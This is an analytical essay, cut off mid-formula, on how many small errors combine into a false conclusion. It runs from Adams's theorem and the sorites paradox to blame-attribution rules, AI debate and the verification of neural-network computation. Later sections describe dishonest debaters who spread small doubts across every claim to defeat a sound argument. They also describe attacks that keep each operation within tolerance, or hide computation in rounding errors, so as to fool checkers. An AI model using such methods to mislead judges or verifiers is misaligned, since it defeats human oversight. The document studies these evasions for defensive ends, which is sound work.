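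Two premises that are each 99 percent likely guarantee a conclusion that is at least 98 percent likely, and ten guarantee at least 90 percent. With a hundred, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. This worst case can occur, as in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. The claim "ticket 1 won't win" is 99 percent likely, and so is the same claim about each other ticket. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. If the hundred premises were independent, the conclusion would still have about a 37 percent chance of being true, but the theorem doesn't require independence.

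Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if removing any one premise would make an argument invalid, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 1 if the sum is larger. So if each premise has uncertainty $\varepsilon$ and the argument needs $1/\varepsilon$ or more of them, the conclusion's probability can be 0.

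An argument is more reliable if it can survive some false premises. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. It would be unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 are, but reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are. Suppose each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. For the second conclusion to fail, at least 30 of the 629 reported Democrats must not be Democrats. The expected number of such errors is about 6.3, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.3 divided by 30, or 21 percent. The weaker conclusion is at least 79 percent likely however the errors are related, while the same assumptions guarantee no minimum probability for the exact count.

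Edgington grants that people's degrees of belief are seldom precise, and warns that a result should not depend on small numerical differences. This is a problem for long arguments, because few people can tell 99 percent confidence from 99.9 percent. In a valid argument with a hundred premises, raising the probability of each premise from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the guaranteed minimum probability of the conclusion from zero to 90 percent.

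### The author who expects a mistake

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in all his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Both attitudes seem sensible, but his beliefs can't all be true. Makinson cites a real example, a mathematician's preface that thanks colleagues for their advice and accepts blame for the errors "to be found herein".

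Makinson tentatively suggests that each belief is rational but the whole set is not. He admits the unwelcome consequence that the author must change his beliefs if he wants a rational set. But the author has no reason to give up any one statement rather than another.

Degrees of belief offer a solution. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains that the author can be slightly unsure of every statement, and that these doubts add up. If the book contains 1,000 statements and he is 99.8 percent sure of each, he should expect about two mistakes. He can be confident of any page and still reject the claim that the whole book is correct.

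The book's errors are in particular statements, but the author doesn't know which ones, so the author's doubt is spread over every statement in it. Adams's theorem applies in the same way whether a reader fears one serious mistake or many, so the reader can't tell from a total uncertainty of 100 percent which kind of error an argument has.

### Steps that are almost true

Edgington's solution to the heap puzzle replaces probability with *verity*, her term for closeness to clear truth. Verity obeys the same arithmetic as probability but doesn't measure doubt. A person who has counted 600 grains has no doubt about their number, but "600 grains make a heap" may still be neither clearly true nor clearly false.

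The 1,000 ways of making "heap" precise can illustrate the idea, and Keefe notes that Edgington also suggests such a picture as an aid to understanding. Let the verity of a statement be the share of these ways on which it is true. Each conditional between 1,100 and 100 grains is false on just one of them, so it has a verity of 0.999. The remaining conditionals have a verity of 1. The thousand shortfalls of 0.001 add up to 1, which is just enough for a valid argument to have a completely false conclusion. On this account, every conditional in the borderline region contributes a small part of the error.

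On this account, each conditional is convincing because it is almost true. Keefe's main objection is that this explanation fails for the short version of the argument. The general premise, that one grain never makes a difference, is false on all 1,000 ways and has a verity of 0, yet people find it as convincing as any single conditional. Edgington replies that the long version is the basic one and that we understand the general premise through its instances. Keefe answers that nobody considers the instances one by one, and that people believe each of them because they already believe that so small a difference can't matter.

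Keefe seems right about this. A writer readily doubts the general claim that every statement in their book is true. But a judge who accepts each step of a long argument because "an error this small never matters" has adopted a false general rule, and checking more steps against that rule won't reveal the problem.

Another objection is that Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. Decock and Douven (2017) try to explain both by deriving verities from how our concepts relate to one another.

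Other theories of degrees of truth place the error elsewhere. Kenton Machina counts an argument as valid only if its conclusion can't be less true than its least true premise. Suppose A is true to degree 0.5 and B to degree 0.2. On the usual definition, "if A, then B" is then true to degree 0.7. The conclusion B is less true than either premise, so *modus ponens* is invalid by Machina's standard. Edgington objects that rejecting *modus ponens* would leave us unable to reason with vague words at all.

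Williamson objects to theories in which the truth of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of truth of its parts. If we remove matching grains from two identical heaps until "there is a heap" is half true of each, such a theory makes "there is a heap on the right and none on the left" half true as well. That is absurd, because the two sides are still identical. Edgington avoids this because the degree of a compound, which she calls its verity, depends also on how its parts are connected, as its probability does.

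### Adding up a hundred crates

In a calculation, the size of each error is a fact, and the only open question is what counts as a "wrong" step. Suppose a clerk adds up the weights of 100 crates. Each weighs 100 kilograms, but he records each as 99 and gets a total of 9,900 instead of 10,000. His errors are all in the same direction, like the cuts in the Vancouver index. The shipper needs a total accurate to within 50 kilograms.

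The clerk might defend his total with an argument like the one about the heap. If the running total is accurate enough after some number of crates, he could say, it is still accurate enough after one more, because a kilogram makes no difference. Williamson's description fits this argument exactly. The running total is 50 kilograms off after 50 crates and 51 off after 51, so the conditional from the 50th crate to the 51st is false, and all the others are true.

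This boundary is easy to find, unlike that of "heap", but finding it doesn't show which entry is to blame. The 51st entry is no worse than the others, and a different crate would have been 51st if the clerk had taken them in another order. Correcting the 51st entry would only move the crossing to the 52nd crate and leave the final total 99 kilograms off. To meet the shipper's limit, the clerk would have to correct 50 entries, and any 50 would do. A chain of reasoning can therefore contain exactly one false conditional even though no single step is responsible for the false conclusion.

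If the shipper had asked only for a total that was "about right", Fine's earlier account would fit better. Suppose those words could reasonably mean any limit from 20 to 80 kilograms. Each limit would make a different conditional false.

Neither account helps much with the entries themselves. If an entry counts as wrong when it is off by more than half a kilogram, all 100 are wrong, and if the limit is two kilograms, none is. Every reasonable limit on the total makes one conditional false, but no consistent standard can single out one entry as wrong, because all 100 have the same error.

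Edgington's approach comes closest to the arithmetic, because it adds up small amounts instead of looking for a single false step. But in the arithmetic, the clerk can check the numbers by weighing the crates. Errors in a calculation can also cancel, whereas one doubtful premise never makes up for another. A hundred weights that are each 1 percent too low give a total that is 1 percent too low, while a hundred premises that are each 99 percent likely may not guarantee the conclusion any minimum probability above zero.

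Whether the clerk's entries are false also depends on what he claims. If he claims that each crate weighs exactly 99 kilograms, all 100 entries are false, but if he claims 99 kilograms give or take two, they are all true. In the second case, his mistake is to conclude that the total is 9,900 kilograms give or take 50, when the entries support only a margin of 200. A judge who makes him state a margin for each entry can reject that conclusion while accepting every entry. The same rule would also lead the judge to reject the total of an honest clerk whose errors happened to cancel, unless that clerk could weigh the crates more precisely or give a reason to expect the cancellation.

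## How could blame be divided among the steps?

If no single step makes an argument's conclusion false, we can still ask how much each step contributed to the error. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several exact rules for measuring such contributions. The rules give the same results when one large mistake is responsible, but quite different results when many small errors produce a false conclusion.

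Suppose a school has $100,000 to spend on ten repairs. Each will cost $10,500, but a builder who wants the work estimates each at $9,500. His estimates total $95,000, so he concludes that the school can afford all ten, which will actually cost $105,000. A judge who allows each estimate to be off by 10 percent of the true cost will accept every step. Correcting an estimate adds $1,000 to the total, so the conclusion fails at the sixth correction, when the total reaches $101,000.

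### Correcting one step

Lawyers often use the *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Here, a step is to blame if correcting it alone would overturn the conclusion. Correcting any one of the builder's estimates raises the total to 96, which is still within the budget. So none of the ten steps is to blame by this test, although together their errors are the only reason the conclusion is false.

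Researchers who study why groups of AI agents fail at a task use almost the same test. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have rescued the failed run. If a run contains several, the earliest is the target. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, use a very similar definition for AgentLocate, a program that looks for the responsible agent and step. Such definitions work well when one mistake ruined the run. None of the builder's estimates meets the definition, but AgentLocate would still name one, because it prompts a language model for the step that best fits.

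Xia and colleagues themselves write that failures in these systems typically grow out of incremental missteps and have no clear origin, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires a single decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the idea of one correct answer because people can reasonably expect different strategies from the agents, so several explanations can be valid even if they point to different steps.

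Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reruns an AI agent from a chosen step and checks whether the outcome changes. Redoing an early step also means redoing everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step from which a rerun still changes the outcome. If the builder correctly redid his estimates from the fifth onward, he would fix six and the conclusion would fail. Starting from the sixth would fix only five, which would not be enough, so Shah's rule would pick out the fifth estimate.

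But Shah reruns the same model without correcting it. Rerunning shows where the outcome depended on chance, so it can miss an error that the arguer makes every time. For example, a builder who understates every cost would probably do so again in each rerun, and the outcome would not change.

### Correcting six steps

Five corrections bring the builder's total to 100, which the school can still afford, and a sixth brings it to 101. A *minimal repair* is a set of corrections that overturns the conclusion but would fail to if any one of them were left out. Correcting any six estimates is a minimal repair, so there are $\binom{10}{6}=210$ minimal repairs. Each estimate is corrected in 126 of them.

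As with the clerk's crates, the step at which the conclusion fails depends on the order in which someone corrects the estimates. Correcting them in order overturns the conclusion at the sixth estimate, while working backward from the tenth overturns it at the fifth.

In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) tested several rules for assigning blame on a simulated payment system whose messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. Sharma planted faults that made an automated agent lose money, along with harmless ones as distractors, and so knew the cause of each loss in advance. Repairing one message at a time identified the cause in all the episodes where a single fault caused the loss and all those where two faults did harm only in combination.

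In another 70 episodes, Sharma planted two faults that were each enough to cause the loss. Repairing either one alone did not remove the loss, so the one-at-a-time method never found the cause. Searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss succeeded every time. Blaming the earliest message that went wrong was right in 53 percent of these episodes, but in only 7 percent of the single-fault episodes. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, so Sharma could replay each episode exactly.

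The search for a smallest set would be less useful to the school. Each of Sharma's 70 episodes had only one minimal repair, which contained both faults, so finding it meant finding the whole cause. The builder's ten estimates have 210 minimal repairs, and each leaves out four estimates that are just as wrong as the six it includes. The search would also take longer, because it would have to rule out 637 smaller sets before it reached a set of six. Sharma's search never needed a set of more than two messages and would have stopped at three.

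### How close a step is to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so the but-for test finds no cause. They remark that in ordinary language we would call the cause "diffuse". Their own definition, put roughly, counts a vote as a cause if it would become decisive after some change in the other votes. The *degree of responsibility* of a cause is

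$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the winner's six supporters would have had a degree of 1. If it had been 1001–0, the degree would have been 1/501.

The builder's estimates have the same structure. After five other corrections the total is 100, and any further correction is decisive, so each estimate has a degree of 1/6. This assumes that we either leave an estimate alone or correct it to the true cost. If we could change an estimate to any figure, raising one by 5 would make every other estimate decisive, and the degree would be 1/2.

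The ten degrees measure how far the conclusion is from depending on a single step. They add up to about 1.67, so they aren't shares of the blame. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the same number to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If each of three parts has a degree of 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two. Similarly, a judge who corrected any five of the builder's estimates would still conclude, falsely, that the school could afford the repairs.

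### Shares that add up to one

The *Shapley value*, a rule from economics for dividing a joint gain, gives shares that add up to the whole. Imagine correcting the ten estimates in every possible order. In each order, exactly one correction overturns the conclusion. An estimate's Shapley value is the proportion of orders in which its correction is the one that does so. In general, let $N$ be the set of $n$ steps, and let $v(S)$ be 1 if correcting the steps in $S$ overturns the conclusion and 0 if it doesn't. The value of step $i$ is then

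$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

For the builder's estimates, the term in brackets is 1 only when $S$ contains exactly five other estimates. There are 126 such sets, each with a weight of 1/1,260, so every estimate has a value of 1/10.

The number 1/10 is also the chance that a given correction will be decisive if we make the corrections in random order. The philosopher Shelly Kagan uses similar reasoning in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) to ask whether buying a chicken harms any chickens. He imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of a purchase is one chicken ordered. A customer can know this without knowing who triggers the order.

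Shah uses the Shapley value because testing steps one at a time can count the same blame more than once. If a failure requires two mistakes, correcting either one would have prevented it, so each appears fully responsible and the two effects add up to about twice the real one. In a small simulation with two such mistakes and a third, irrelevant step, Shah's method gave the mistakes values of 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step a value near zero.

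If the school's budget were 95.5, correcting any one of the ten estimates would overturn the conclusion. All ten would then be to blame under the but-for test, each with a degree of responsibility of 1, though their Shapley values would still be 1/10. Under the but-for test, the same ten errors can therefore all be to blame or none of them, depending on the budget, which has nothing to do with the quality of the estimates. The Shapley value avoids this problem, but when all the errors are equal it depends only on how many there are.

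### One large error among small ones

Now suppose the builder understates one repair by 6 and four others by 1 each, and gets the remaining five right. His total is still 95 and the true cost 105. Correcting the large error brings the total to 101 and overturns the conclusion, while correcting all four small errors brings it only to 99. The but-for test now picks out the large error, as do the other rules.

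A step passes the but-for test if its error is larger than the margin by which the false conclusion holds, which is 5 in this example. So whether any single step passes depends on how concentrated the error is. If one error is exactly 5 and five others are 1 each, again no step passes, but the minimal repairs and the Shapley value still distinguish the large error from the small ones.

| Rule | Ten errors of 1 | One error of 5, five of 1 | One error of 6, four of 1 |
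|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No step | No step | The large error |
| Minimal repairs | 210, each with six steps | Five, each with the large error and one small one | One, the large error alone |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 each | 1/2 each | 1 for the large error, 0 for the others |
| Shapley value | 1/10 each | 5/6 for the large error, 1/30 for each small one | 1 for the large error, 0 for the others |

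In the middle case, the large error has the same degree of responsibility as each small one, because each becomes decisive after one other correction. But the large error's Shapley value is 25 times that of each small one. If we correct the six errors in random order, the large one is decisive unless it comes first, while a small one is decisive only if it comes second, after the large one. A reviewer with time to fix only two estimates would do better to follow the Shapley value, because every minimal repair includes correcting the large error.

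If one step has an error of 6 and four have errors of 1, none of these rules assigns any responsibility to the small errors, even though they make up 40 percent of the total error. This is because the rules depend only on whether the school can afford the repairs. If we instead measure how far the total is from the true cost, each step contributes its own error, so the small errors share the responsibility.

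### When only the conclusion is known to be false

To apply these rules, we need to know the true cost of every repair, but a judge often knows only that the conclusion is false. An engineer with a broken machine is in a similar position, and *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) works out what the engineer can infer. One example is a circuit with five components that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should return 10, which is binary for 2, but it returns 01. One component could have caused this alone, and so could either of two pairs of other components.

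A *conflict set* is a set of components that can't all be working, given how the machine is built and what it did. Reiter credits the idea to Johan de Kleer, who also used it in a theory of diagnosis published with Brian Williams in the same year. A *diagnosis* is a set of faulty components that would explain the machine's behaviour, with no component in it that we could assume to be working. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the smallest sets that contain at least one member of every conflict set. ("Smallest" here means that we can't remove anything from the set, so one diagnosis may have more members than another.)

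Suppose the judge learns only that the repairs will cost more than 100. The ten estimates can't all be right, but any nine of them could be, if the remaining repair were expensive enough. The only conflict set is therefore the whole argument. Reiter's rule against suspecting more components than necessary then gives ten diagnoses, each saying that a single estimate is wrong by more than 5. All ten are mistaken, because the rule treats an error spread across the estimates as if it were hidden in one of them.

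Pricing the repairs one at a time would correct this only slowly. Suppose the judge learns that one repair will cost 10.5. Its estimate is wrong, but an error of 1 is too small to explain the overspend, so each diagnosis now contains that estimate and one of the other nine. Each further price would reduce the error still to be explained, but until the sixth price came in, every diagnosis would add only one unpriced estimate to those already known to be wrong.

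Knowing that no estimate is off by more than 1 helps much more. If any five estimates were right, the total could then be at most 100, so each of the 252 groups of five is a conflict set. The smallest sets that contain a member of every conflict set are the 210 groups of six, which are also the minimal repairs. If the judge also learns that the total cost is exactly 105, the only diagnosis left is that all ten estimates are wrong.

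Suppose a judge has checked that no step's error exceeds $t$, and the argument reaches its false conclusion by a margin $m$. The judge can then infer that more than $m/t$ of the steps contain errors in the same direction, but not which steps they are.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

A well-known case in moral philosophy raises a similar question about people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with a button that slightly increases the electric shocks to the same thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of one button, but when all the torturers press theirs, the victims are in agony.

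McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, describes two explanations Parfit gave for why each torturer acts wrongly. The first is that pain can get worse imperceptibly, so each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of each of a thousand people, which is a lot in total. The second is that each torturer belongs to a group whose members together inflict agony. Parfit at first recommended the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it. But in *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew this advice and argued that we never need to appeal to what groups do.

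The draft also separates two situations that are easy to confuse. In both, many people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to wounded men in the desert. While the cart has room, each pint gives every man a drop more. Once it is full, another pint makes no difference, because a pint overflows. The builder's estimates resemble both situations. Each correction adds 1 to the total, like a pint poured into a cart with room, but no correction changes the conclusion by itself, just as a pint poured into a full cart helps no one.

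Parfit holds that when no one person's act makes a difference, people can act wrongly together even though none of them does so individually. Similarly, the ten estimates together make the conclusion false, although none of them does so alone. Parfit's claim is about what people's acts actually cause, while blame attaches only to individuals and depends on what they had reason to believe. Here a single builder made all ten estimates, so we can blame him even if we can't fault any one of them.

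Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, uses a simpler case to answer the objection that a harmless torturer does nothing wrong because he makes nobody worse off. Each of a thousand people can raise the power of a machine by one level. At level 0 the victim feels no discomfort, and at level 1,000 the discomfort is horrible, but the victim can't tell neighbouring levels apart. Elga compares two lotteries for setting the machine. The first picks a level from 0 to 999 at random, and the second picks a level from 1 to 1,000 at random. We can match their outcomes so that the second lottery always gives a level one higher than the first. If one more level never makes the victim worse off, as the objector believes, it should be permissible to choose the second lottery.

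However, both lotteries give the same chance of every level from 1 to 999. The first also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of level 0, whereas the second has the same chance of level 1,000. The second is clearly worse for the victim, and it would be wrong to choose it. So either some level is worse than the one below it, or an act can be wrong even if it is guaranteed not to make anyone worse off. Either way, the objection fails. Elga doesn't have to say which level is worse, and so avoids the disputes about vague boundaries.

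McMahan compares the torturers, whose shocks he assumes are barely noticeable, with a thousand people who each give such shocks to a different thousand victims. Each of them causes as much pain in total as a harmless torturer does, but a million people are slightly annoyed and nobody is in agony. McMahan finds these acts less seriously wrong, and concludes that the seriousness of an act depends partly on the size of the harm it contributes to. The effect of an error in an argument also depends on the other errors it combines with. The same ten errors would mislead nobody if they were spread across ten schools, each with nine accurate estimates and one that was 1 too low. Each school would see a total of 104 and know that it couldn't afford the repairs.

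### Which step is to blame?

None of the builder's ten estimates is to blame in the sense that correcting it alone would overturn the conclusion. If we correct the estimates one by one, the conclusion fails at one of them, but which one depends on the order we choose. We can also give each step a degree of responsibility or a share of the blame, but all ten steps get the same number.

Steps can also receive equal blame when only one contains the error but nobody knows which. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows who it is. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But they define the degree of *blame* as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what he knew before acting, which is 1/10 for each marksman. Someone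 could find out who had the live bullets by inspecting the rifles, but a closer look at the builder's estimates would only confirm that each is off by the same amount.

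## What can recursive debate find by descending into an argument?

Recursive debate relies on the premise that if a claim is false, either one of its sub-claims is false or the sub-claims don't establish it. So a false claim always leaves something to dispute one level down, and an honest debater who can find it at every level will eventually reach a leaf that the judge can decide.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. He has to divide his seven between the numbers below 8, which include four primes, and the numbers from 8 to 15, which include two, so at least one of his figures must be wrong. If he says four and three, his opponent disputes the three. He then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and she disputes the two. After two more rounds he has to maintain that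 15 is prime.

The judge checks some additions and tests whether one number is prime, without counting the primes. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the more than $10^{30}$ numbers of up to 100 binary digits takes 100 rounds.

### Finding the first step on which two computers disagree

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) applies the same idea to a client that lacks the computing power to run a long computation and hires several servers to do it. The client is guaranteed the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

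Suppose two servers start from the same state, run the same $T$ exact steps and report different final states. A referee, who can be the client, asks both for the state after $T/2$ steps. If they disagree about it, they first diverged in the first half, so the referee searches there next. Otherwise the referee searches the second half. After about $\log_2 T$ rounds, or 20 for a million steps, the referee has found a single step before which the servers agree and after which they don't. The referee then carries out that step, which shows that at least one server got it wrong.

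In each round, each server can send a *hash* of its memory instead of the whole memory. A hash is a short string computed from the memory's contents so that nobody can feasibly find two memories with the same one. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, explain how to build this hash as a tree. The server hashes each word of memory, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove what a particular word contained, it supplies one hash from each level, or about 30 hashes for a billion words. The referee's work therefore grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the memory.

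An honest server can win such a dispute without any insight. It has run the same computation, so it only has to compare its record of the correct state after each step with its opponent's claims. A debater who faces an unfamiliar argument often has no such record. In the factoring example, the debater knew that her opponent's conclusion was false but had no correct answer for either half of his argument.

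### Disputing the inference

In an ordinary argument, every sub-claim can be true and the conclusion still false. Suppose a debater argues that a bridge is safe because it carried a 40-tonne lorry ten years ago and nobody has altered it since. Both statements may be true, but the bridge may have rusted. Barnes and Christiano added a question about the round as a whole to their debates, which lets an opponent accept both statements but dispute the inference drawn from them. The debaters can then treat that inference as another claim and divide it into sub-claims about rust and load.

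Barnes and Christiano also introduced *recursion payments* to stop dishonest debaters from repeatedly returning to the same question. They could do this when the debater who chose the next claim was picked at random, and the debate might never reach a leaf. With recursion payments, both debaters say after each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next claim. If both will, one is picked at random to choose.

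As a side effect, these payments can discourage debaters from pursuing small disagreements. If descending ten levels costs a debater more than she can gain by showing that a leaf is slightly wrong, she does better to stop early, even if she is right.

### Why a small error in every step survives the descent

The dishonest debater who counted one prime too many had to give whole-number counts for the two halves of his range, so at least one of those counts was wrong by at least one. Most measured quantities can be divided more finely, so an error in them can be split between the parts.

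Suppose a surveyor adds up the lengths of 1,024 sections of pipeline and gets a total 10 metres too long, because each measurement is about one centimetre too long. The judge accepts any length within five centimetres of the truth.

| Sections covered by the claim | Error of the claim | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 m | False |
| 512 | 5 m | False |
| 64 | 63 cm | False |
| 8 | 7.8 cm | False |
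| 4 | 3.9 cm | Acceptable |
| 1 | 1 cm | Acceptable |

The premise fails between the fourth and fifth rows. The claim about eight sections is false, but both claims about four sections are acceptable and the surveyor added them correctly. His opponent can't avoid this by choosing another branch, because all the branches are alike. Searching for the first running total outside the judge's tolerance wouldn't help either, because the section that takes the total past that point is no worse than the others, like the 51st crate in the clerk's total.

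She can still object to the inference. If two lengths are each within five centimetres of the truth, their sum is only guaranteed to be within ten. But this objection works only if the surveyor has said how accurate his figures are. If he has just called them "accurate", the judge may agree that two accurate lengths give an accurate sum, which is the same reasoning as in the heap paradox.

Barnes and Christiano found a similar difficulty when examining an honest argument. In one partly completed tree of about 30 claims, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was too much to expect.

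Their scoring rule explains why the judge had to be so confident. It rewards each debater according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim 99.9 percent and her opponent gives it 96 percent. If the claim is true, she gains $\ln(0.999/0.96)$, or about 0.04, over her opponent. If it is false, she loses $\ln(0.04/0.001)$, or about 3.7. So the judge has to be about 98.9 percent sure of the claim before the honest debater comes out ahead on average. A judge who is 98 percent sure will side with her opponent, even if the claim is true.

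Small doubts like these can defeat a sound argument. If 30 independent claims are each 96 percent likely, the chance that all are true is only 29 percent. A debater who wants to discredit a true conclusion can therefore raise a doubt about every claim that is too small for the judge to rule on, just as the surveyor exaggerated every length. Barnes and Christiano's evidence comes from a single unfinished tree about physics, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is.

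### Giving every claim an error limit

The premise holds again if every claim states how large its error may be. Suppose a claim gives the value $v$ for a quantity whose true value is $t$, with an error limit of $e$. The claim is true if $|v-t|\le e$. To support it, the arguer makes two sub-claims whose values add up to $v$ and whose limits add up to no more than $e$. If both sub-claims are true, then

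$$|v-t|\le|v_1-t_1|+|v_2-t_2|\le e_1+e_2\le e,$$

and the main claim is true as well. So if the main claim is false, at least one sub-claim must be false or the arguer must have added wrongly, and the judge can check the addition. A set of limits that add up in this way is an *error budget*.

If the surveyor promises a total accurate to within one metre, the limits for his 1,024 sections can average no more than about a millimetre, and his errors of a centimetre are ten times as large. He could give a section in difficult terrain a wider limit, but only by narrowing the limits of other sections. Since the error in his total is ten times its limit, at least one claim at every level below must have an error at least ten times its own limit. At each split, his opponent only has to follow the half whose error is larger relative to its limit, until she reaches a single section.

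This works only if the judge can measure precisely enough. The judge must now notice an error of one centimetre, although five centimetres was acceptable before. If the same pipeline had a million sections, the error limit for each section would average a thousandth of a millimetre.

An error budget, like the margins on the clerk's entries, does not account for the chance that honest errors will cancel. If a surveyor makes errors of up to one centimetre per section in random directions, her total will usually be within 40 centimetres of the truth, but from the limits alone she can guarantee only that it is within about ten metres.

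Arguments in words often have no unit for measuring error. Adams's theorem lets us use probability instead, but nobody can estimate the probability of a statement such as "the patients in this trial resemble other patients" as precisely as a long argument requires. An honest arguer has to set a high limit on how likely such a premise is to be false, and after enough of these premises she can guarantee almost nothing about her conclusion. A dishonest arguer can state a low limit that the judge cannot test. If the judge rejects every limit that lacks evidence, many sound arguments will fail too.

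The sub-claims' limits can also simply be added together only when the quantities themselves are added. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters can combine many lines of evidence by letting an opponent challenge any part of a summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general. If an error in one sub-claim shifts the conclusion by three times as much, that sub-claim's limit has to count three times in the budget.

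### Disputes about neural networks

Engineers face this problem when they check which machine ran a neural network correctly. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Graphics processors perform many additions at once and in different orders, so two machines that both work correctly can disagree slightly almost from the start. A search for the first disagreement would then lead to an operation that neither machine got wrong. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that dispute procedures usually rely on two correct runs giving identical results.

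One solution is to make the results identical again. For *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues wrote versions of common operations that always add numbers in the same order on any hardware. Their referee first finds the training step at which two companies' results diverge, and then the operation within that step. Carrying out one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Fixing the order added about 60 percent overhead to both training and running a language model with a billion parameters on one type of processor. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports much smaller overhead. It is motivated by the concern that an operator could hide data or extra computation in rounding errors that nobody can verify. Statistical checks can limit how much an operator hides this way but can't rule it out.

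*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts small differences between runs of a neural network and gives each operation its own tolerance. Anyone who reruns the network and finds too large a difference can challenge the result. The two sides then repeatedly halve the network until one operation remains, which took 11 to 13 rounds in tests on four networks. If someone had spread a deviation thinly across the whole network, the search would end at an operation within its tolerance, and the challenger would lose.

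Yao and colleagues therefore tested whether small deviations could add up to a wrong answer. They searched for changes that would make a network give a different answer while every operation stayed within its tolerance. The results depended heavily on how they set the tolerances:

| Tolerance for each operation | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rounding error possible in theory | 15–59% of attacks succeeded | 6–13% |
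| Limit that random rounding errors would rarely exceed | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Differences measured between real processors, tripled | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover target answers that were easier or harder to reach. In the first row, each operation stayed within what rounding could theoretically cause, yet the attacker often changed the answer of the language model BERT-large. The attacker produced this diffuse error on purpose. The limit in the second row uses the $\sqrt{n}$ rule for random errors and was tight enough to stop every attack on BERT-large.

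The zeros in the last row are encouraging, but they come from one method of attack. Yao and colleagues did not carry the error limits through the whole network, which they considered impractical for deep networks, so they have no proof that the accepted deviations stay small in total. In the image classifier ResNet-152, the failed attacks on the easiest targets got 4 percent of the way to a different answer under the measured tolerance, 8 percent when it was doubled and 12 percent when it was tripled. If that rate held, a typical attack would succeed at 25 times the measured tolerance.

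A tolerance can separate honest from dishonest results only if honest errors are much smaller than harmful ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) compares the two at different levels of precision. With a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, honest rounding errors were about as large as the changes an attacker needed, so almost no threshold could tell them apart. With 32-bit numbers, honest errors were far smaller than the smallest harmful change.

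### Keeping a running total of errors

In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) use an error budget in a working system. They consider a company that has promised to add noise while training a model, so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. The noise makes the model less accurate, which gives the company a reason to cheat. The company's graphics processors do most of the computation. A protected part of the main processor, which the company can't tamper with, repeats some of the steps and compares the results.

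Ge and colleagues found that no single tolerance worked well. Honest results usually differed very little, but on rare steps they differed by more than ten times as much. A tolerance near the usual difference would stop honest training runs. One wide enough for the rare steps would let a cheat deviate by that much at every step, and they warn that these deviations would accumulate without bound.

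Their checker therefore records the size of every deviation it accepts and stops the training when the total exceeds a limit. Honest runs stay far below this limit, but a cheat who stays just below the tolerance at each step soon exceeds it. Unusually large differences prompt a more precise calculation and count toward a separate limit. The system slowed language model training by 4 to 15 percent, while doing everything in the protected processor took at least eight times as long.

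This wastes less of the allowance than setting a limit for each step in advance, because steps with small errors leave more for the others. But the checker records the size of each error and not its direction, so errors that cancel use up as much of the allowance as errors that all point the same way.

### Checking steps at random

Ge and colleagues' checker saves time by repeating only a random selection of steps. Suppose an argument has $N$ steps, of which $k$ would fail if the judge checked them. If the judge picks $m$ steps at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of finding at least one failure is

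$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^m.$$

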